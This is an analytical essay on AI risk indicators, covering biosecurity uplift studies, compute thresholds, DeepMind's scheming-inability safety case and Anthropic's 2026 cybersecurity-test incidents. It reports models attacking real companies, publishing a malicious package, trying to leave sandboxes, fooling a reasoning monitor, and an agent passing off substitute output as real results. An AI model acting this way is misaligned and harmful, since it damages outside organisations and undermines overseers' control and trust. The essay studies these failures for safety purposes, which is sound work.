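Models with lower starting scores tended to gain more, and these weaker models are the ones most likely to get clear readings. But the correlation (−0.42) is at least partly suspect. Wang and colleagues calculated each gain by subtracting the starting score from the final one, so a model that started low through bad luck would tend to show a large gain anyway. Two models got slightly worse overall. In one scenario, the programs mostly measured the wrong property for the goal, and some models made their proposals worse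 by relying on them.

ABC-Bench gave every model tools and compared the results with those of human experts on three laboratory-related tasks. After Liu and colleagues corrected for refusals, all the models outscored the median expert on all three tasks, though some models refused so often on one task that their results there mean little. The experts had up to five hours per task but averaged only between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1, partly because of programming mistakes, so outscoring them is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the experts had doctorates or equivalent experience, and a system that does better than they do on these tasks can probably replace some of the help an attacker would have wanted from them.

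There is fairly good evidence that a model with tools can do computer work that used to need an expert, but much weaker evidence on how far the tools are responsible. This affects how reassuring it is when a test of the model alone shows no warning. Such a test will pick up much of the improvement if most of it comes from better models. But if most of it comes from better software, the risk can grow while the model's score stays the same.

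A system's user can limit how well it performs. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult computer-based problems. Novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with models also outperformed experts who had worked without AI. Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't drawing on the models' full abilities. The study had only 57 participants, and they all knew whether they had AI help. Even so, a test of novices with a model could understate the risk from a system that needs less human direction.

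### A required step outside the computer

Almost all of this work took place on a computer. The laboratory trial that the CSIS guide cites tested what happens when novices have to do the physical work too. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models, with the models' safety classifiers off. The participants attempted a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

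Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text does.

The attack formula left this step out. With $S$ for the hands-on skill to carry out the work, it becomes:

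$$H = I \land M \land S \land (E_{\text{model}} \lor E_{\text{software}} \lor E_{\text{human}})$$

Forgetting a required step makes an alarm look more serious than it is, while forgetting an alternative route has the opposite effect. If $S$ is rare, a model could pass every test of written expertise and still enable few attacks.

A missing step doesn't necessarily make a clear reading more valuable. If only one in ten otherwise capable attackers could do the physical work, whatever their source of expertise, the risk from the monitored pathway and the background risk would both fall about tenfold. A clear reading would then remove the same share of a smaller total. But a hired expert may well have the hands-on skill. In that case, the missing skill would mostly block the two AI routes, so the human route would account for more of the remaining risk and a clear reading on the model would remove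 a smaller share of it.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling results across tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Mid-2025 chatbots probably gave novices a modest benefit at most.

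Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the effect of added scaffolding and tools, such as software that automates laboratory work. The robot in ABC-Bench is an early example of such a tool, although a person still had to set it up and tell the model what was where. If machines take over more of the physical work, they could also supply part of $S$.

OpenAI hypothesises in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and knowledge that people rarely write down, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It tests for this with four sets of questions, and the updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the indicative threshold on three. The laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that good answers to such questions remove the obstacle, at least for someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The answers might be enough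 for a trained person who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the main novelty was the product's tools. It connected a new model, from the same family as the company's earlier o3, to a web browser, a terminal for running code, and users' other data. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first product OpenAI had classified that way.

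The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met the definition. It called the decision precautionary, explaining that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several minor gains could together cross it. The same reasoning applies to tools, since a better search function or a longer memory may look too small to justify a new classification. A developer that judges each addition separately could therefore cross the threshold without noticing.

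Outside testing by SecureBio gives some idea of what the tools added. ChatGPT agent performed roughly as well as o3 on tasks where finding and analysing multiple sources helped little, and better on tasks where it helped more. On ten very hard questions that depended on literature search, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio had chosen ones that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap. ChatGPT agent also had a different underlying model from o3. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if retrieval accounted for much of the improvement.

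When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a specialist biological program, the agent couldn't install or run it, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results. ABLE avoided this problem by installing the software in advance. The two tests therefore measure rather different systems, though both involve a language model and biological software.

In many of its tests, OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could reason its way to a solution, so it regarded a score as contaminated if the model had found the answer online. That is sensible for measuring reasoning, and also when the model finds the test's own answer key, since an attacker's actual problem won't have one. But if the model finds a published paper that solves the problem, an attacker can use the same paper, and excluding the success would leave out part of the danger.

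Whether to allow browsing in a test depends on which claim the score is meant to support. A test without browsing estimates $E_{\text{model}}$, but the expertise an attack needs can come from any source. OpenAI reported several biology results with browsing enabled, which are more relevant for judging the product's risk.

### Run-time computation and training thresholds

Some regulators look at how much computation went into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), instead of testing its capabilities directly. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that both thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after training, when people run it.

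A training compute threshold works as an indicator to the extent that training determines what a model can do. Run-time computation, known as inference, weakens that link because a developer or user can let a model reason longer, sample many answers and keep the best, or run several copies together. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a system that uses more computation at run time. These figures are illustrative, and the amount of training that inference can replace varies by task.

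The second system would still fall below both thresholds if its training computation were counted perfectly, so this is a bypass rather than a measurement failure. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat it as a loophole that developers could exploit deliberately, but it can also arise by accident when users spend more on running a model than its developer expected.

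Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that many current techniques for using extra run-time computation stop helping after a certain point. A user who had 100,000 times the usual run-time computation for a model at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, might find no good use for most of it. Getting past such a limit takes substantial research, but once researchers publish a better method, others can copy it.

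Cost is another limit. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that heavy run-time computation could be uneconomic for developers because it makes each use of the system more expensive. This is a good argument about a company serving millions of people, but it is weaker for an attacker, who may need only one success and can stop paying after it.

One repair, which Pistillo and Villalobos propose, is to convert unusually heavy run-time computation into an equivalent amount of training. In their example, a thousandfold excess at run time counts as roughly a hundredfold increase in training, so a regulator would treat a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, well above the EU threshold. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from extra run-time computation. This would be simpler to apply because a regulator wouldn't need to track how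 people use each model.

A regulator could also count all the computation used in developing and running a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that cloud companies could track heavy use, but they would have to learn something about what customers were doing, which is more intrusive than watching for large training runs. It's also unclear what to count. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* observes that several parties can share the work and that a "single run" often has no clear beginning or end. Someone could stay below a per-run limit by dividing the task.

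Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening. That seems right, since a very large training run is still a good reason to look closely at a model, although a small run is a much weaker reason to stop looking.

### Testing the model with its tools

The natural remedy is to test the whole system. Liu and colleagues recommend this as a principle for biosecurity benchmarks, because people rarely use modern models without search or other software. Companies have partly adopted it, as Google's tests with likely scaffolding and OpenAI's classification of Astra show. This is a large improvement for tools that already exist, because a test like ABLE can reveal a dangerous combination that a written biology exam would miss.

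Evaluators have to choose which tools to give the model, and their choice can affect the result. OpenAI acknowledged in the ChatGPT agent card, and repeated in August 2026, that its evaluations are a lower bound because different scaffolding, longer runs or further training could reveal more capability. A lower bound is enough to justify an alarm, since a capability that appears with one set of tools is clearly achievable. An all-clear requires an upper bound, or at least a good argument that other tools wouldn't make much difference.

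Giving the model every available tool at once may not establish an upper bound on what it can do with them. Wang and colleagues found that unsuitable tools made some models' proposals worse, so the most dangerous combination may be a small, well-chosen one. Twenty optional tools allow more than a million combinations, and nobody will test them all. But most would be pointless, and experienced testers could probably find many of the promising ones, so the number of combinations isn't the main obstacle.

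Tools that don't exist yet are harder to deal with. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems with fewer errors had appeared since their trial. Cai and colleagues expect tests built around particular programs to become outdated quickly, and they recommend measuring more general abilities that carry over to new tools. This is probably the best available approach, and it would be reassuring for a while if a model struggled with all unfamiliar software. But the ability to use new software also makes a model commercially useful. A threshold low enough to flag every model with that ability would flag nearly every good model, and the test results still wouldn't show what the next program will be able to do.

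It may also be unclear who should run a new test. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the company that deploys it, the people who use it, and those who fine-tune it or build scaffolding around it. The developer usually tests before release, when much of the eventual system doesn't exist yet. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can test again and restrict what users connect to it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't do much about new combinations. This is one way background risk can rise while old readings still show no warning.

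Even a product that one company controls can change quickly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory off and limits on its terminal's network access, and said it might revisit both. The product apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. It stopped working through long chains of searches and code, began answering after a single short step of reasoning, and scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio was using at the time. A change in the opposite direction could raise its scores just as suddenly, and would go untested under a rule that requires testing only when a company releases a new model.

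## When severe harm needs neither stealth nor situational awareness

Developers use indicators of stealth and situational awareness to rule out scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Stealth is a model's ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness is its knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. A model that lacks both would presumably be a poor schemer, but it might still do great damage if its tools come with broad permissions, such as the right to change live software or connect to the open internet.

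### DeepMind's argument from inability

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for the internal deployment of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning its use by people inside the company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an argument with two branches. One holds that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The other uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. With $K$ for stealth, $W$ for situational awareness and $H$ for severe harm by a misaligned model, the argument is:

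$$H \Rightarrow (K \land W), \qquad \neg K \lor \neg W, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Under the first premise, every minimal cut set includes both capabilities, and a clear reading can rule out a harm only when that condition is met. Developers rarely state this condition so openly, and the reviewers praised the safety case for being explicit. DeepMind also doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good, because the argument should hold even if they are bad.

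The first premise rests mostly on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting the analogy.

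DeepMind claimed expert consensus on situational awareness and cited two works. The reviewers read the first, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, as showing that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but not how much. The second, a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

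DeepMind itself listed several weaknesses in the safety case. An AI might act too fast for its overseers or write code they can't follow, and companies might supervise AI less closely than staff to save money. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise.

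### Harm through excessive permissions

The reviewers tested the first premise by looking for credible pathways to severe harm that don't depend on stealth or situational awareness. They described three scenarios in which an employee accidentally creates the danger by giving a model more access than its task requires or by checking its work too lightly.

| Scenario | Capabilities the model needs | How severe harm could follow |
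|---|---|---|
| A researcher runs a safety test with a powerful account and an open internet connection | Cybersecurity and long-term planning | The model establishes itself outside the company's control |
| A coding assistant changes software close to live services, and a reviewer approves the change | Writing and modifying code | Cloud services fail for payment companies, airlines and hospitals |
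| A security tool writes a patch that contains a new weakness, and the company releases it | Cybersecurity, and writing and modifying code | Outside attackers exploit the weakness on a large scale |

Stealth and situational awareness would help in all three, but the reviewers class neither as necessary. With $P$ for excessive permissions, $C$ for technical competence and $X$ for whatever else a schemer would need, the harm now has two pathways, and a clear reading on stealth or awareness rules out only the first:

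$$H = (K \land W \land X) \lor (P \land C)$$

The coding scenario is probably the most convincing of the three because the model could cause the harm by mistake, without having any harmful goals. In the safety-test scenario, the model copies credentials to an outside location and sets itself up there, and it's less obvious why a model without hidden goals would do that. The reviewers, a small team, judged all three scenarios moderately plausible unless the company adds further layers of protection, but they gave no numerical estimates.

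Other pathways need only one of the two capabilities. The reviewers thought a model would probably need situational awareness to undermine a company's safety systems deliberately, but generally not stealth, because people can't closely check everything that AI writes. They therefore recommended that DeepMind show that *both* capabilities are absent. This would cover pathways that need either one, but not the three in the table. It also wouldn't cover staff relying on AI so heavily that they stop understanding their own systems, which could happen even with a well-behaved model.

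### The language model and the system around it

DeepMind gave no detailed description of the system that its safety case covered, so the reviewers built their own model of one. Its eleven components form four layers:

- **Human governance:** the person who sets the task, and the person who reviews the work and can intervene.
- **Orchestration:** the scaffolding, the software that assembles prompts and context, and the memory.
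- **Inference:** the language model.
- **Control and execution:** access rules, the gateway to tools, safety monitors, logs, and procedures for escalating incidents.

The reviewers say that DeepMind tested only the language model. This is slightly too strong, since by their own account many of the tests had the model operate a Linux computer, which takes some tools and scaffolding. But those were test environments, and DeepMind did not say what tools, access or human checks the model would have in actual use.

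The other components can supply some of what the model lacks. A model that could never work out on its own where it is running may find the answer in its instructions, a retrieved document, or notes from an earlier session. Most of DeepMind's awareness tests lasted a single session, and nine of the eleven depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. Such tests could easily miss knowledge that builds up through use. Harm can also occur without stealth, because a series of actions can be harmful as a whole even if each one looks innocent to a monitor.

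A test of the whole system would catch some of these cases. But even a perfect test of the system's stealth and situational awareness would miss harm from excessive permissions, because that harm depends on neither.

Permissions can also change much faster than capabilities. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. That may be reasonable for a claim about what models can do, although the reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve many of the underlying skills because customers want them. But an employee can give an existing model access to a critical system in an afternoon.

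### Whether human accidents refute the claim

The reviewers also looked for historical cases of severe harm under ordinary oversight. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act, which regulates advanced AI, and a risk scale from a British security agency.

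One of the reviewers' two main examples meets this threshold. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. A developer's error caused the crashes, without any covert behaviour.

In the other example, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. This shows how quickly an ordinary error can do damage, but the loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold.

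The reviewers also mention Société Générale without giving details. In 2008, the French bank lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders built up huge unauthorised positions and hid them with fictitious trades. The loss is easily large enough to count as severe harm, and a trader defying his employer resembles a misaligned AI more closely than a careless programmer does. But he had to hide what he was doing, which suggests that deliberate harm sometimes requires stealth. The case therefore counts against DeepMind's position only on how much stealth is needed, and only if the reviewers are right that the trader was less stealthy than the best humans.

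A stricter definition would weaken the CrowdStrike example too. Another DeepMind paper from 2025 describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Even a very expensive computer outage might not meet that definition.

One could also object that CrowdStrike and Knight Capital were accidents, whereas DeepMind's claim is about a model with bad goals. Taken literally, DeepMind's premise is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, which CrowdStrike contradicts under the reviewers' definition of severe harm. But the argument could still hold with the weaker premise that oversight stops people who *try* to cause severe harm.

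CrowdStrike is also some evidence against the weaker premise. If one approved change can do this much damage by accident, a saboteur with the same access would need approval for only one change, and could choose which. But nobody knows how many dangerous changes the same kind of oversight has caught. Companies release an enormous number of updates for each one that ends in disaster, and a process that lets through a rare mistake might still stop most deliberate attempts. So the case shows that oversight can fail, but not how much stealth a saboteur would need.

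Accidents are more directly relevant because AI systems have them too. Suppose one privileged software change in a billion causes severe harm by mistake, and a company makes a million such changes a year, for an annual risk of 0.1%. If AI agents raise the number of changes to 100 million with the same error rate as humans, the annual risk becomes about 9.5%, even if the agents are perfectly aligned. These numbers are invented, but the risk would rise in the same way for any small error rate.

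Whether AI accidents count against DeepMind's safety case depends on what it claimed. The text repeatedly refers to severe harm *via scheming*, but the top-level claim in the diagram is much broader, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

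The narrow version is much easier to defend, because scheming is covert by definition and so takes at least some stealth, and accidents don't count as scheming. But under that version, a clear reading from the indicator doesn't reduce the risk from any other pathway. The broad version would be far more reassuring, but the coding scenario is a counterexample, because a misaligned model can make an ordinary mistake as easily as an aligned one. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments covering the other pathways.

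DeepMind's framework also covers deliberate misuse and AI that speeds up AI research, but the reviewers note that it doesn't cover harm from mistakes, which DeepMind recognises as a separate kind of risk. An engineer's badly supervised coding assistant could therefore fall outside both the safety case and the framework.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Three months after the review appeared, Anthropic disclosed incidents that resemble the reviewers' scenario of a safety test with too much access. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the first disclosure, but nearly all the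 detail comes from Anthropic's own account.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

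| Version of Claude | What it did | How its reasoning described the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside company's systems after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |
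| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside party's machine after its target became unreachable | Part of the exercise |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon the task as soon as it recognised it was impossible. The command for doing so didn't work, and the model tried to give up seven more times. In this case, the badly built test was a large part of the problem.

The incidents match only the first half of the reviewers' scenario, in which a mistake in setting up a test lets a model affect real systems. Anthropic found that none of the models had copied itself elsewhere or pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise, and the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

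Anthropic also found no attempt by any model to conceal its actions, yet the models went unnoticed for a long time. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, it reached two, and neither had detected anything. The fourth incident took place in January and came to light only in August. DeepMind's argument assumes that overseers are watching closely enough for a model to need stealth, but nobody was watching that closely in these incidents.

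### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic said the models had acted on a false belief. They had been told to attack a target and assured that nothing around them was real, so they treated real companies as part of the game. Anthropic considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It added that situational awareness helps a model make aligned decisions, but that Claude had misjudged its situation.

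If that explanation is right, poor situational awareness *contributed* to the harm. The second pathway in the formula would then include the absence of awareness:

$$H = (K \land W \land X) \lor (P \land C \land \neg W)$$

Finding that a model lacks situational awareness would rule out the first pathway but show that one condition for the second is met. Engineers call a fault tree non-coherent when, as here, the same event can make the system safer in one combination of events and more dangerous in another. An indicator based on such an event can't show on its own that the system is safe.

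In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and revised its explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. It now identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when it could cause harm.

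The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. It could apparently recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the task.

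Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on publishing the malicious package, it answered yes in up to 88% of replies. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen close to zero, although it had since received more evidence that the internet was real.

Anthropic then used resampling to test whether the stated belief had caused the behaviour. Researchers went back to a chosen point in the transcript, edited the evidence the model could see, and reran the model from there many times. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it.

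When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet reliably stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

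A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when the model took three turns in between. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but usually said it had permission to attack. Extra evidence that the company was real barely reduced the share of replays in which the model kept interacting with the company's systems, from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in those replays the model mostly just read data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

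In July, the internal research model's behaviour seemed encouraging because it had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in some of the other replays, but Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

Resampling starts each replay partway through, so the model sees a record of its own earlier misbehaviour and may simply continue it. Other AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. But these problems affect comparisons between edited and unedited versions less than they affect absolute rates, and Anthropic's new explanation is less flattering to the company than the old one.

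The revision also changes what we can conclude from the incidents about situational awareness. Mythos 5 was capable of situational awareness but didn't use it well, while Opus 4.7 correctly recognised a real company and attacked anyway, so this pathway doesn't seem to require a lack of awareness. In each incident, the model had access to real systems, enough technical skill, and a willingness to keep going, none of which a test of awareness measures.

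The finding of no concealment also needs qualification. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers presented the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of replies, compared with 13%). Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The model's insistence that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. A model that misjudges its situation can evidently escape notice without trying to hide anything.

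### Replications in simulated environments

Anthropic simulated the incidents to find out how newer models would behave. One simulation was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Another set of tests gave models ordinary programming and data work that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

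| Version of Claude | Took a severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the comparison, did far better than Mythos 5 in the exercise, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. This looks more like an unusually bad result for Mythos 5 than a steady fall in reckless behaviour in such exercises. In the sandbox tests, however, the newest models did better than all the others.

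Anthropic warns against taking the rates at face value, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions. In every run with severe harm, the model had expressed a belief that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. The belief was correct in these tests, so some of the harmful actions may be less worrying than they look. But a model that relaxes its standards whenever it believes its environment is fake will sometimes be mistaken about that, as Mythos 5 was.

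The results also suggest that capability is a poor predictor of this danger. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable model in its comparison, yet it took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. An indicator that measured only capability would rate Mythos 5.1 as about as dangerous as Mythos 5, or more so.

Anthropic tests models' behaviour as well as their capabilities before release, but it acknowledged that its behavioural audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real (Anthropic has since added one). The incidents, which put outside organisations at risk, happened during capability testing, when the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off so that evaluators could see what the models could do.

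### How close the incidents came to severe harm

The damage was small, far below $1 billion in losses. Anthropic considered the most serious impact in its July report to be access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It believes the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in isolation to check them. The package repository removed the package within an hour.

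To cause severe harm, a reckless model would probably need much greater reach, such as control over updates to millions of computers. CrowdStrike had that reach when it made an ordinary mistake, while Anthropic's models were reckless but had little more than an open internet connection. Recklessness and wide reach have now occurred separately, which makes the combination more credible, but we can't estimate from these incidents how likely they are to occur together.

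The frequency of such incidents is also hard to judge. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Seven runs is a minute fraction of that total, but it doesn't show how often a model with an impossible task and an unintended route to the internet would attack someone, because most of the transcripts didn't combine those two conditions.

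Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the safeguards on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Two other reports suggest that the problem extends beyond misconfigured tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, including one type in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged them much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal real-world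 effects.

The incidents support the reviewers' more limited point that a model with excessive access can cause harm without using stealth or acting on an accurate picture of its situation. They don't show that DeepMind's indicators would have missed these models, because Anthropic hasn't reported how the models would score on DeepMind's tests of stealth and awareness. Some might well score higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

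Independent confirmation is still missing. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its account of that incident. It also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR appears to have published no findings from that investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a separate, fairly brief report based solely on the company's August risk report.

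## Disempowerment without an AI that seeks power

In each of the 2026 incidents, investigators could identify the step where a model did something it shouldn't have. Gradual disempowerment may have no such step, because every AI system involved can be doing roughly what its users want.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work, consent and participation. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and at least grudging consent from everyone else. Culture needs people to make it and pass it on. An institution that badly mistreats the people it depends on risks strikes, lost revenue or revolt.

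AI could weaken this dependence in all three areas. Companies that replace workers with cheaper AI outcompete those that don't, and people lose both wages and a role in business decisions. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. In culture, AI produces more of what people read and watch and gives governments new ways to influence what people think and do.

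These changes can reinforce one another. As AI companies provide more of a government's revenue, they gain influence over its rules, and looser rules let them replace workers faster. Citizens who object may then find it harder to organise, because AI shapes much of what they see and hear. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes, though they disagree about how strong the effect is.

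An indicator of power-seeking covers only part of this harm. Let $Z$ stand for an AI that seeks power and manages to take it, $G$ for AI that can cheaply do most of what institutions now need people for, $A$ for its widespread adoption, and $F$ for people's failure to stop or reverse the process. Leaving aside power grabs by people, the permanent loss of human influence $D$ is then:

$$D = Z \lor (G \land A \land F)$$

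An indicator reading that shows no power-seeking is evidence only against $Z$. The rival pathway still needs very capable AI, but that AI doesn't need goals of its own.

$F$ is probably the weakest part of the argument. Even if AI did 90% of all work, the people doing the other 10% could have a lot of leverage if their work were essential. People would also still have votes, property and legal rights for much of the transition, and would be disempowered only if they failed to use them effectively.

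The harm also has to be permanent, which makes it harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. It adds that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. People depend completely on electricity grids, for example, and still control them.

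### Loss of control inside one organisation

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a version of this pathway that could happen inside one company. A team first uses AI for low-risk work such as documentation and unit tests. The AI does well, so the team gives it more autonomy and checks its work less. It takes over tasks that senior engineers used to do, with less and less supervision. Eventually it writes most of the new software, or runs much of the company's research into new AI models.

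The reviewers call the result a functional loss of control. To control a system, people have to understand what it is doing and be able to intervene when something goes wrong, so staff lose control as their understanding fades, even if the model is perfectly aligned. The only capability this pathway strictly requires is agency, the ability to act with some independence, which developers build in deliberately because customers want it.

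The reviewers consider this pathway highly plausible unless oversight is strong, but consider their scenarios about excessive permissions only moderately plausible. They point out that organisations drift this way even in industries with decades of experience managing danger. However, they give no example from an AI company and don't estimate how often the drift goes far enough to matter.

Over-reliance does harm mainly by making other failures worse. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of dangerous mistakes in AI-written code, but years of good results make them careless and they come to catch only 50%. Five times as many mistakes now get through, although the model makes no more than before. A test of the model would show no change, or even an improvement.

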